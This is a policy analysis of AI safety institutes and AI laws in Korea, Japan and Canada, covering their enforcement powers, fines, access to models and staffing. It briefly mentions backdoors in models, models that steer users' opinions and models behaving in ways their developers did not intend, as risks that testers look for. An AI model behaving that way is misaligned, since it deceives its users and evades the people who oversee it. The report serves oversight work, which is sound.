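The ministry does not appear to have announced any fact-finding investigation by early December 2026, although it could have opened one quietly. The lack of announcements is expected under the grace period and is weak evidence of how companies have behaved.

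The exception for serious harm works better for duties whose breach causes visible harm. If a hiring system rejected thousands of applicants because of their sex, the victims or the press might notice, and the ministry could investigate. But a missing risk report on a large model causes no immediate harm, so under the current policy the ministry might not ask for it until after the kind of accident the report was meant to help prevent.

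### A developer that submits nothing

Suppose the grace period has ended, and an American company with no Korean office sells a chatbot in Korea. The company has annual revenue of 1 trillion won. It trained its latest model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold, and the model meets the decree's other conditions. The company sends nothing to the ministry.

1. **The breach.** The company has broken Article 32. The ministry cannot fine it for that alone.
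2. **The suspicion.** Officials have no report from the company on file, so that part is easy to establish. They still need to show that the company owed them one, and the company has not published how much computation it used.
3. **The investigation.** The ministry asks for the training records through the company's domestic representative, which the company must have because of its revenue. If the company had failed to appoint one, the ministry could fine it up to 30 million won immediately. If it has a representative but refuses to produce the records, Article 43 provides no fine for the refusal. The ministry would have to estimate the computation from public evidence, such as the company's purchases of chips.
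4. **The order.** The ministry concludes that the model is over the threshold and orders the company to submit its results by a set date. The company may dispute the finding.
5. **The fine.** The date passes, and the ministry fines the company the maximum of 30 million won.

The fine is 0.003% of the company's annual revenue, an amount it earns in about 16 minutes. A company ten times as large would earn it in about a minute and a half. If the ministry could issue a new order every month and fine the company each time, refusing to comply for a year would cost the company 360 million won, less than 0.04% of its revenue.

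At the rate assumed earlier, training this model took about 139 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the company would have spent about $278 million on computation, more than 13,000 times the maximum fine.

A large developer would probably submit something anyway. A risk report costs little to write, and a public dispute with the government is bad for business, particularly if the company hopes to sell to Korean ministries. The fine would be least likely to deter a developer with something serious to hide, since 30 million won would be very little to pay to keep it secret.

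### The revision of the Act

The National Assembly amended the Act twice before it took effect. The second set of changes, passed in December 2025, had little to do with enforcement. Some took effect with the Act in January 2026, and the rest were due on 21 July, along with changes to the decree. Shin & Kim's summary of the draft changes lists priority for AI products in public purchasing, help with the cost of AI services, money for start-ups and rules for new AI research institutes. It mentions no change to investigations, orders or fines.

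A broader revision began in late March 2026, when the ministry set up a study group of about 50 people. According to Lee Na-yeon, the group has three divisions, one each for academic and legal experts, industry and civil society. In September, a drafting group that includes the division heads began turning the discussions into articles of law. Besides the existing disputes, it is looking at AI agents and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. Where the divisions sharply disagree, it may write two or more versions of an article. The ministry aimed to move ahead with the changes in the last quarter of the year.

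Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, argues in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) that the Act needs structural repair. Park thinks the ministry copied much of its approach from the EU, then changed direction through decrees and guidelines instead of going back to parliament. The Act was originally meant to protect everyone affected by an AI system, but the ministry's rules shifted the protection towards "users", who include businesses that buy AI and build services with it. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system, for example, the developer would owe its duties mainly to the hospital, although the patient bears the risk and the hospital controls how its doctors use the system. Park's criticism is somewhat more credible because the ministry's own research grants funded the study.

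This affects enforcement as well as fairness, because a corrective order is useful only if the company that receives it can fix the problem, and a developer often cannot control what a hospital does with its product. Park wants the law to define more clearly the roles of developers and of businesses that use their systems, and to separate rules for AI systems from rules for products and services built on them. In its national action plan, the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, which coordinates AI policy across the government, had already called for amendments to the law.

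On 6 November 2026 the council adopted principles for all future AI legislation. Under these principles, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before they propose new ones (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Members of the current National Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The council's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public (Jo Byeo-ri, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*).

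The principles allow separate laws for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover, and possibly for AI data centres. The government intends to clarify companies' existing duties and avoid adding new ones. That should help with the definition of high-impact AI, and it makes a much larger fine, or a duty to give testers access to models, less likely in the near future. But if AI misuse poses a real danger to people's lives, safety or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it, the government will seek new legislation quickly.

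The council also created a task force on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The task force has until June 2027 to find ten additions to the national action plan. These could include stronger powers over the largest models, but the council has not said so.

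## Japan's institute inside an information-technology promotion agency

Unlike Korea's institute, Japan's has no article of law dedicated to it. The Japanese government set it up in February 2024 by administrative decision and put its secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). Parliament has since passed the AI Promotion Act, which does not mention the institute. Twelve ministries and five public bodies, mostly research institutes, have input into its work.

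### What IPA is in law

IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, the Japanese legal form for public bodies that do the state's work outside a ministry. It has its own legal personality. The minister in charge sets its goals and pays it an operating grant. Its work includes running the national examinations for IT engineers and publishing warnings about software flaws. In 2026 IPA changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency but kept its Japanese name and legal form.

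The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) supervises IPA. A July slide presentation by the institute (J-AISI, 2026) also lists a second supervisor, the Digital Agency, which runs the government's IT policy.

The institute appears to have no separate legal personality. Under the spending plan in METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), IPA receives a grant for the institute and hires companies to do some of the work. IPA would therefore probably be responsible for any leak of a developer's secrets, as ETRI would in Korea. But some of the staff also hold posts at RIKEN, a research institute, and the Japan AI Safety Institute reports that it must follow several organisations' rules for handling information. A developer would want to know which rules applied before sharing an unreleased model.

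### Why the AI Promotion Act is not its legal basis

In December 2023, then prime minister Fumio Kishida gave the instruction that led to the institute at a meeting of the government's AI Strategy Council, according to the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute. Ten ministries and five public bodies jointly founded it two months later, according to J-AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The government then made the institute Japan's central body for AI safety in its 2024 innovation strategy, a policy document it rewrites every year.

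The AI Promotion Act does not name the institute, though descriptions of the institute often treat the Act as its legal basis. The institute was almost sixteen months old when the government promulgated the Act in June 2025. Akiko Murakami, the institute's director, summarised the Act for companies in March 2026 in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート 2026年度以降の活動の方向性について* (2026). That outline covers the Act's principles, a headquarters for AI strategy, a basic plan, the government's tasks and the duties of companies, but not the institute. The outline published by the Foreign Press Center Japan (FPCJ, 2025) also omits the institute, which appears only in a separate list of policy measures in the same publication.

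The Act created the AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister heads and every minister belongs to, so it is easy to assume wrongly that it also created the institute. The Act also requires an AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet has used to give the institute work. This links the institute to the Act indirectly, but the cabinet can change the plan without a vote in parliament. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025 and replaced it seven months later. It could presumably drop the institute from the next one without breaking the Act.

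### Who can give the institute an order

Control over the institute is unusually dispersed.

| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Government policy on AI safety | A council of senior officials, led by the Cabinet Office |
| The institute's projects | A steering committee, chaired by the institute's director |
| The extra money for 2026 | The Cabinet Office, which transfers it to METI, which pays IPA |
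| Contracts and pay rules | IPA, under METI's supervision |
| Research by the partner bodies | Each body, under its own ministry |

The twelve ministries and agencies on the council include the National Police Agency and the ministries for defence, foreign affairs, health and transport. Most send officials of about bureau-chief rank. The Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第３回） 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of a March 2025 meeting, also lists the presidents of RIKEN, IPA and the national communications laboratory. The steering committee draws on the same organisations, but at division-head level. Murakami, who chairs it, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

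No minister below the prime minister controls both policy and the host agency, IPA. The Cabinet Office leads on policy, while METI supervises IPA but is only one of the council's twelve members. When Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wanted a larger institute in December 2025, she instructed both the minister for AI strategy and the minister for the economy.

The institute has little authority over its partners either. It has agreements with all five public bodies, including its own host, but the Cabinet Office concedes that the institute has not come to direct their work and only uses what they produce. For example, the National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making the output of Japanese language models safer, and the institute supplied it to other countries under its own name.

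It is also unclear who would receive a power to compel developers if parliament created one. The council is a meeting of officials and has no authority over companies. Some of its members have such authority, but their seats on the council do not extend it to the institute. For instance, the police can search a company's offices with a warrant, but the institute's testers cannot use that warrant to run experiments on the company's model.

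It would be simplest to give the power to a minister and let the minister entrust the technical work to IPA, which already helps investigate some cyber incidents. The institute's staff would then test models in IPA's name.

One advantage of dispersed control is that the council already includes ministries that may have legal powers over a tested product. If a test showed that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, for example, the health ministry would already be on the council and might have powers over the chatbot. In the revised AI Basic Plan of July 2026, the Cabinet Office (2026) promises a mechanism for feeding the institute's results into ministries' rules and guidelines. Until that mechanism exists, a ministry can receive a bad result without acting on it.

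### Guides and testing tools

Most of what the institute has published is advice for companies. Its two main guides, both from 2024, cover what to examine when evaluating an AI system's safety and how to plan and carry out red-teaming. The institute revised both in March 2025. The revised evaluation guide adds material on systems that handle images or sound as well as text, and the revised red-teaming guide adds detailed procedures from a trial on a prototype system.

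A company that wants to follow the guides still has to turn general advice into test questions, find suitable data and work out how to score the answers. In September 2025 the institute released free software with tests and data based on the guides. Companies can change the code to suit their products, and about ten of them joined a task force to discuss improvements.

The Japan AI Safety Institute has also published guidance on AI incidents, data quality and the job of a chief AI officer. It helps METI update the government's voluntary AI guidelines for business, and its staff have helped draft Japanese versions of international AI standards. A working group of more than 30 organisations tries out safety evaluation in fields such as robotics and health care. The institute describes this work in its annual national status report.

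The Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, prepared in January 2026 in response to proposals from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), states that the institute had produced only guides because it lacked the people and money to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. NEC and other contractors had made a tool that automatically checks for harmful output, apparently the software released in September. The institute also had not looked for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a model misbehave, or tested whether a model steers its users' opinions.

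The Cabinet Office was making the case for a bigger institute, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses. Elsewhere it credits the institute with leading part of the international network's joint testing. But the institute's own account is similar. In a presentation on its plans for 2026, J-AISI said that it had so far mainly been making the "yardstick" and now had to start measuring with it. That is a slow start for a body whose purpose is to evaluate AI, though it did need the yardstick first.

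### The plan for 200 people

The official source of the 200-person target is Takaichi's instruction to the AI Strategic Headquarters on 19 December 2025. She called for an institute on the scale of Britain's, with staff from every ministry and from industry and universities. On the same day the LDP published *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), a set of urgent proposals in which it used the British institute as the benchmark and asked for 60 people as a first step.

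The institute had 31 staff at the time, including people with other jobs, and still had about 30 in March 2026. The Cabinet Office's draft plan, which officials presented to other ministries in April, contains a roadmap:

- 60 people within about a year, in the fiscal year that ends in March 2027;
- 100 people within about three years, by the fiscal year that ends in March 2029.

The roadmap's final figure is half the prime minister's target. The revised AI Basic Plan of July calls for more specialist staff but gives no number. Britain's institute aims to grow to 300 people.

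Reaching even 60 staff will take some effort. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office began asking ministries to lend the institute staff for one or two years, and by April it was planning for 13. That would bring the total to about 44, so the institute would have to hire the other 16 or so. Five of the 13 would work on guidelines, data quality and certification for fields such as health care and finance, and only three on security. Officials on short loans can explain the institute's work to their own ministries when they return, but they are unlikely to be able to find hidden faults in a frontier model.

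AI specialists command high salaries, and the Japan AI Safety Institute reports that limits on public-sector pay make them harder to recruit during a national shortage. METI and IPA have been revising IPA's pay rules so that the institute can offer higher and more flexible salaries. IPA's legal form helps here, because an incorporated administrative agency has more freedom over pay than a ministry does.

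Money is a smaller problem than it was. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 gave the institute 380 million yen, about $2.5 million. The one for fiscal 2025 provided 23 times as much to strengthen it, 8.8 billion yen, or a little under $60 million. That money has to pay for evaluation methods, a test facility, computing power and research on robots that work beside people, and other bodies will do some of this work. Supplementary budgets are also one-off, and the Cabinet Office was still looking for a stable source of funds in April. A specialist considering a job at the institute might reasonably wonder how the salary will be funded in three years.

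### What access to models the institute has

The institute signed its memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Takaichi. Under the main terms listed by the Cabinet Office, the two sides will share information and good practice on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and exchange views on where the technology is going. The list does not include early access to Anthropic's models. The full text might go further, but the same document mentions pre-release testing agreements in its entry for the American institute and privileged access to leading models in its entry for the British one, and has nothing similar in its entry for Japan's.

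OpenAI seems to have an agreement with the institute too, since Park Jong-jin mentioned one when reporting on Korea's agreement in June 2026. The institute's March 2026 status report mentions only Anthropic, so the OpenAI agreement may have been made between the two reports.

Japanese officials hope such agreements will achieve more. Under the April draft, the institute would build its own test facility with IPA and the communications laboratory, then check for dangerous uses in new products from companies that had signed memoranda. The roadmap mentions chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. Staff would use Japan's security clearance system to protect sensitive information, which should make developers more willing to share it. The LDP wants developers around the world to commission the institute to test their frontier models before they announce them.

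The institute can ask a developer for an unreleased model, a version with the safeguards removed, internal test results or accident records, but the developer can refuse any of these requests and need not delay a release for testing. Without the developer's consent, the institute can study only models that are already on sale or free to download.

The government also has mixed aims in dealing with developers. At the October meeting, Takaichi thanked Amodei for cooperating with the institute and, in the same remarks, asked for more investment in Japan. The April draft gives the institute itself the purpose of making Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in. This purpose may make companies more receptive to the institute, but a damaging test result would be as awkward for it as for Korea's institute.

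The institute's need for access to AI models has become more pressing. The cabinet revised the AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026 after the arrival of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos raised fears of more serious cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026). Under the revised plan, the institute will collect information on the cyber abilities of AI models and evaluate them, and it will evaluate frontier models for threats to national security. The Cabinet Office adds staff and test facilities for this work but does not give the institute a right to obtain the models.

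### Proposals to change its legal position

None of the official plans from December 2025 to July 2026 would give the institute its own statute or legal personality. The closest is the LDP's proposal to make the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor of the institute's work, with regular grants from both the Cabinet Office and METI. In January, the Cabinet Office treated this as a medium- to long-term task. In April, it noted that the change would require amending the law and that officials should examine it during the spring. The governance chapter of the July plan does not mention the proposal.

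Joint supervision would put the office that makes AI policy in charge of the institute meant to inform it, and would probably make the funding steadier. The institute would still be part of IPA, and a developer could still refuse to cooperate with it. The government's promise in the July plan to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act as frontier models improve could lead to a bigger change. Under the April draft, the institute is already expected to give technical help with drafting binding rules if Japan decides it needs them.

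## What Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government ask of developers

Under the AI Promotion Act, the Japanese government can ask AI developers for information and advise them to change their products, but cannot force them to do either. Companies have a legal duty to cooperate but face no penalty if they refuse, so the Act reaches only the second step of the ladder of powers. In November 2026 the government outlined an amendment that would add orders and penalties, but it had not yet sent a bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

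### A law mostly about the government's own work

A Japanese basic law sets the principles and goals for a whole field of policy, such as education or the environment. It usually requires the government to write a plan, and often creates a headquarters of ministers to oversee the work. Most of the rules that officials and courts can enforce are in other statutes.

The AI Promotion Act follows this pattern closely, though its title does not include the word "basic". Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the government's English version, has 28 articles in four chapters: general provisions, basic measures, the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategic Headquarters. Most of the articles set out tasks for the state, such as supporting research, sharing computing facilities and training specialists. The first two chapters took effect on 4 June 2025 and the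 other two on 1 September.

The Headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan for the cabinet to adopt. The cabinet can use the plan to direct ministries, but not to create powers over companies, because a cabinet decision is not an act of parliament. The government would have to amend the Act to get stronger powers, and in the July 2026 plan it promised to keep the Act under review.

The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in its comments on the June 2026 draft of the plan that the public consultation had lasted less than a week, and asked for about a month. A short consultation is a much less serious fault in a plan that only guides ministries than it would be in rules that companies had to obey.

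### The articles that concern companies

Article 7 is the only article that puts a duty on businesses. Anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, or who uses AI in a business, must cooperate with the AI measures of the state and local governments. The text of the bill, published by the Cabinet Office, requires research bodies and citizens only to "endeavour" to cooperate.

Japan's 2025 AI law requires developers to cooperate with government policy, but the duty is vague and carries no penalty. It covers a bakery that takes orders through a chatbot as well as a company that trains frontier models, and it does not specify any documents that either must hand over. A developer could refuse to share its test results and still argue that it was cooperating in other ways.

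Article 13 requires the state to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. The official summary of the interim report behind the Act proposed basing them on the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Guidelines have the least legal force, since a company can decline to follow them without breaking the law. They may still influence a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care, but the court would have to apply another law to make the company pay.

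Article 16 is the most important provision when something goes wrong. It gives the state several tasks:

- collecting information on how people develop and use AI in Japan and abroad;
- analysing cases in which AI, developed or used improperly, has infringed people's rights or interests;
- considering how to prevent such cases;
- using the results to give companies and others guidance, advice and information, and to take "other necessary measures".

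The last phrase does not let officials order a company to withdraw a product, because a binding order needs a clearer basis in statute. The article also gives them no right to demand records or enter premises. By itself, it allows them only to make requests, although a company that refuses one may breach Article 7.

Providing information could include telling the public that a company had refused to cooperate, though the article does not mention naming companies. Such publicity might worry a consumer brand, but it would probably worry an obscure developer of hacking tools much less.

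Article 25 lets the Headquarters ask ministries, local governments and public agencies for the materials and explanations it needs. The Headquarters may also request cooperation from private companies, but only when this is especially necessary, and the companies can refuse without any consequence under the Act.

The public agencies include IPA, which hosts Japan's institute. The Headquarters could therefore ask IPA for test results that a developer had refused to give it directly. The Act does not settle whether IPA could withhold results it had promised to keep secret. A developer sharing an unreleased model with the institute would be wise to cover this in its agreement.

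### How requests work in practice

A request or advice to a company under Article 16 is administrative guidance, which Japanese ministries have long used to influence companies without formal orders. The Administrative Procedure Act, a general statute, limits the practice. Officials must remember that guidance depends on voluntary cooperation, and they must not treat a company worse for declining to follow it. They must normally put the guidance in writing if the company asks.

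Companies often comply anyway. They may need the same ministry's approval for something else, or want to avoid a public quarrel. These reasons are weaker for a foreign developer that offers its product over the internet and needs no Japanese licence.

An early case involved OpenAI's Sora 2, which turns written instructions into video. Soon after its release on 30 September 2025, users were making videos with recognisable characters from Japanese anime and games. Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister for AI strategy, told reporters on 10 October that the Cabinet Office had asked OpenAI not to do anything that might infringe copyright. Masaaki Taira, then digital minister, hoped that OpenAI would act voluntarily and suggested that the government might otherwise use the AI Promotion Act.

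The government seems to have made an ordinary request first and saved the Act for later, although the whole Act was already in force. Using it would have added little, since Article 16 would have allowed the government to study the case and give more advice. On 3 October, a week before Kiuchi's press conference, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised rights holders everywhere more control over the use of their characters, so his promise is poor evidence that the Japanese request worked.

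A more serious case involved Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which users had produce sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent around the start of 2026. The Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards. On 16 January Kimi Onoda, by then the minister for AI strategy, said the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if the situation did not improve.

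X had already announced limits on editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. But other governments, some with stronger laws, were also pressing X at the time, so Japan's influence is hard to separate from theirs. No provision of the AI Promotion Act would have let Japanese officials compel an answer from X or switch off the image tool.

Japan's institute had no visible part in either case. It could have helped without new powers, because anyone with an ordinary account could check whether Sora 2 still copied characters or Grok still undressed people. The Cabinet Office could then have compared the results with the companies' promises. The institute would have needed the companies' help to find out why the safeguards had failed.

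The government's own inquiries provide better evidence of refusals. The Cabinet Office set up a working group to review the law, and the group recorded in an outline on 18 November 2026 that some companies had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16, according to *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), a report by the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The outline does not name the companies or specify what officials had asked them for, which matters because refusing to fill in a survey would be much less serious than refusing to explain a dangerous fault.

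### Why the drafters left out penalties

Japan had considered stricter rules before choosing this law. In May 2024 a government team examined how to treat developers of high-impact, high-risk AI in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024). By February 2025, when an expert study group published its interim report, the government had moved away from stricter rules. CSIS (2025) contrasts that report with two more interventionist ones from the first half of 2024 and describes Japan as slowing its move to regulate AI.

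The drafters thought too much regulation might hold back innovation, and the government believed Japan was already behind in developing and using AI. They wanted to regulate by law only where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily, Jiji Press reported when the government's AI Strategy Council approved the draft interim report in December 2024. But they also wanted a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information. The Act created that basis and relied on companies to answer.

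The study group also thought existing laws could deal with many risks. Hospitals, banks and carmakers already have regulators, so a new AI regulator might duplicate their work. This argument is good for AI used in a regulated business but weaker for a general-purpose model, because the developer may not belong to a regulated industry and the harm may come from a user the developer has never met.

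Akiko Murakami, the director of Japan's institute, was deputy chair of the study group, according to AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). The institute therefore had a voice in the discussion, even though the Act leaves it out. The government consulted the public on the draft interim report and received 4,557 comments, all but 340 of them from individuals.

The lack of penalties has drawn criticism from people who want different things. In August 2026 *Shimbun Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, attacked new government principles for generative AI as watered-down regulation. The non-binding principles concern transparency, including for people who fear that developers are infringing their copyright. Technology companies complain instead of unfairness. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops Japanese language models, told the working group that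 rules that did not cover foreign services would leave the burden on companies in Japan.

Some advocates of deregulation no longer aim only to loosen rules. In a June 2026 opinion on rules for the AI era, seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Council wrote that reform should include new or stricter rules where the risk calls for them. They also asked for better enforcement, so that companies that obey the rules do not lose out to those that ignore them.

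The drafters reserved legal compulsion for cases where voluntary action could not be expected, and the government now has recorded examples of companies that would not even answer questions. By the drafters' own standard, these refusals are a reasonable case for a power to require information, though they do not by themselves justify a power to stop a product.

### Other laws that can compel a developer

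Developers in Japan must still obey other laws. Some of these give the government all the powers that the AI Promotion Act lacks, but each law covers only part of what a developer does.

| Law | Who can act | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the Protection of Personal Information | Personal Information Protection Commission | Collection, use and security of personal data, including in training |
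| Antimonopoly Act | Japan Fair Trade Commission | Unfair treatment of rivals, suppliers or customers |
| Medical devices law | Health ministry and prefectures | Software that counts as a medical device |
| Copyright Act | Courts, usually at a rights holder's request | Infringing copies and outputs, and training outside the Act's exceptions |
| Criminal law | Police, prosecutors and courts | Crimes that people commit with AI or while developing it |

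The data-protection law is the most obvious one to use against a developer of general-purpose AI. The commission can demand reports, inspect premises and issue orders. A company that defies an order can be fined up to 100 million yen, about $628,000. The law also covers foreign companies that handle the data of people in Japan in order to supply them with goods or services.

In June 2023 the commission warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data without consent and to tell people in Japanese how it would use their data. This was also guidance, but unlike the Cabinet Office in the Sora 2 case, the commission could have taken formal measures if it had found a breach. That power probably makes its requests more effective. But like its Korean counterpart, the commission can act only on matters that involve personal data.

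The medical devices law has a similar limit. The health ministry can keep an unapproved diagnostic program off the market, but a general chatbot that gives bad medical advice may fall outside the legal definition of a device.

At their first meeting, on 28 October 2026, members of the working group said the biggest gap in these industry-specific laws was that they apply close to the point of use and so leave the development and testing of models largely unregulated (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討*, 2026). A hospital regulator, for example, cannot easily supervise a model that its developer has not yet released.

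### The 2026 review

The Act requires the government to review how the Act is working and take any measures it finds necessary. Fear of cyberattacks and of models behaving in ways their developers did not intend made that review urgent. At least four of the working group's seven members also sat on the expert bodies that settled the interim report in 2025, so new people with stricter views do not fully explain the turn towards penalties.

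Some members thought Article 16 worked only partly, and that it might be time to make certain disclosures compulsory. They also discussed whether officials should be able to demand a report when harm is likely but has not yet happened. The article's provision on analysing harmful cases covers only harm that someone has already suffered, which is too late for a model that could help disable a power grid.

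The outline of 18 November would keep the existing approach for most AI. New duties would apply only to providers of services capable enough to play a central part in serious harm, such as cyberattacks, attacks with chemical or biological weapons, or major disruption caused by a model's unexpected behaviour. The duties would also cover foreign services that people in Japan used to a certain extent. A company that only built a product on another company's model would probably not have the same duties as the model's provider.

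On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel set out a draft bill based on this work. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report, says the bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks. The most detailed account is *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), on a small technology news site. The inspections and the sizes of the penalties below come from that account. The government plans to submit the bill in the 2027 ordinary session of the Diet and could still change these details before then.

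| Step on the ladder | AI Promotion Act now | Planned amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to cooperate without penalty | Yes, Article 7 | Stronger duties for providers of the most capable AI |
| Power to require information | No | Yes, including reports of serious incidents |
| Power to enter and inspect | No | Yes, if safeguards seem inadequate |
| Power to order | No | Yes, after a recommendation |
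| Penalty | No | Fines of up to 100 million yen and up to a year in prison |

The working group wanted penalties to be "indirect". The government would first recommend that a provider with poor safeguards improve them, then order it to do so, and penalize it only if it defied the order. Failing to make a required report, or making a false one, would also be punishable. An earlier Kyodo report, carried by iFeng, said the aim was to be able to deal with malicious companies that refuse to talk.

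Indirect penalties are less likely to deter a company from research, because it would know exactly what it must do to avoid punishment, but they work poorly in a fast-moving emergency. If a model were already helping criminals attack hospitals, a recommendation followed by an order could take longer than the attack. Members had raised the possibility of emergency orders and of immediate punishment for some breaches, but the outline rejected direct penalties for developing or using AI.

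Korea's law apparently provides no fine for a company that refuses to cooperate with an investigation. Japan's planned law would avoid this weakness by making it an offence to withhold a required report. The maximum fine of 100 million yen would be about 30 times Korea's, but still small for a large developer. The company in the Korean example, with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, would take in that much in about eight hours. Its managers might worry more about a prison sentence if they were in Japan.

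Developers disagree about how far the law should go. Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported binding duties for frontier developers to report serious incidents and publish a risk report every six months. Google warned against rigid rules and pre-release requirements, and wanted incident reports only for cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. That limit would leave officials uninformed about near misses, which are often the most useful warnings because nobody has been hurt.

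The amendment could also mention Japan's institute in the Act for the first time. The outline lists a larger role for the institute among the matters the law should settle, and Faisal reports that the institute would assess how capable a model is and whether its safeguards are adequate. A model's capability could also determine whether its provider has any duties. The working group compared laws in Europe and the United States that use training computation as the threshold, but some members wanted to measure capability too, since developers may soon need less computation to build an equally dangerous model.

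A threshold based on a model's abilities would give the institute's tests legal weight, and would give a developer near the threshold a reason to refuse them. The outline does not separately require developers to let the institute test a model before release. Officials might be able to demand a developer's own test results, but these would be least reliable when the developer had tested badly. Unless the bill gives someone the right to run new tests, the institute could have to judge an unreleased model from its developer's paperwork.

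## Canada's institute as an office within a ministry

Canada's institute is an office inside the industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. No statute created it, and it has no separate legal personality. François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched it in Montréal on 12 November 2024, about seven months after the federal budget set aside money for it.

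### What a ministry office is in law

A Canadian ministry acts in the name of the Crown, the legal person of the Canadian state, so a developer whose secrets the office leaked would have to sue the federal government. International agreements are also made above the level of the office. For example, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's web page lists a memorandum with Australia on AI safety that is between the two countries' industry departments.

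The office answers to a minister, and the government has already moved it from one minister to another. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wrote its November 2024 briefing note on the institute for François-Philippe Champagne, and the next year's for Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation. Because no act establishes the office, the government could also merge it with another, change its tasks or close it without a new law. Members of Parliament could object when they vote on the ministry's spending.

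An office can use only the powers its minister has. Some of these powers are strong. Under the Investment Canada Act, for instance, the government can block a foreign takeover that threatens national security. But OpenAI can sell ChatGPT to Canadians without buying a Canadian company, and no law lets the ministry demand a model or its test results solely to check whether the model is dangerous. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) presented the institute alongside a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed before it could give a minister such powers.

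### Who chooses the research

The institute began with C$50 million (about US$36 million) over five years. This was roughly 2% of a C$2.4 billion package for AI in the 2024 budget, and less than Japan set aside to strengthen its institute in a single supplementary budget. According to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024), more than half of the institute's funding, C$27 million, is for the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity. CIFAR runs one of the institute's two research streams, and the National Research Council, a federal research agency, runs the other.

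| | CIFAR's stream | National Research Council's stream |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ministry | Contribution agreement, which funds an outside body on set conditions | Memorandum of understanding |
| Who sets the direction | A panel of experts | The government, according to its own priorities |
| Projects by late 2025 | Ten small, high-risk projects and two longer collaborations | 13 projects |
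| Examples | Fake evidence and other synthetic content in the courts; AI that treats dialects unfairly | Deepfake detection; safe robots; risks from AI agents; benchmarks |

Researchers sit on CIFAR's panel alongside people from the charity itself, the National Research Council and three national AI institutes: Mila (Montréal), the Vector Institute (Toronto) and Amii (Edmonton). The panel was to use the international scientific report on AI safety, led by Mila's founder Yoshua Bengio, to set its first priorities. The three institutes help guide a programme that also subsidises them to hire scientists, as Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it gives the institutes an interest in how the programme's money is spent.

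The ministry's office oversees the whole research agenda, but CIFAR's researchers work at some distance from the minister, so they may be freer to reach conclusions the government dislikes. Their projects are slow, however, and a grant programme would give little help to a minister who wants to know within weeks whether a particular chatbot is safe. The minister needs the government stream or the office's own staff for that.

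### Testing and staff

The government does not appear to have published how many people work at the institute, but the team is probably small, judging by its budget. After CIFAR's share, C$23 million remains for the office and the National Research Council's projects, or C$4.6 million a year. If each employee cost C$200,000 a year, that would pay for 23 people and leave nothing for computers. The ministry may cover some salaries from its general budget, so the number could be higher, but it is unlikely to come close to the 200 at Britain's institute.

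Most of the testing the institute has made public was joint work with other countries. It helped publish model test results at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It then joined multilingual evaluations led by Singapore and Britain, contributing Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, according to the later briefing note by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. With Australia, it leads the international network's research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images and sound. It also signed a C$1 million partnership with the British institute in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

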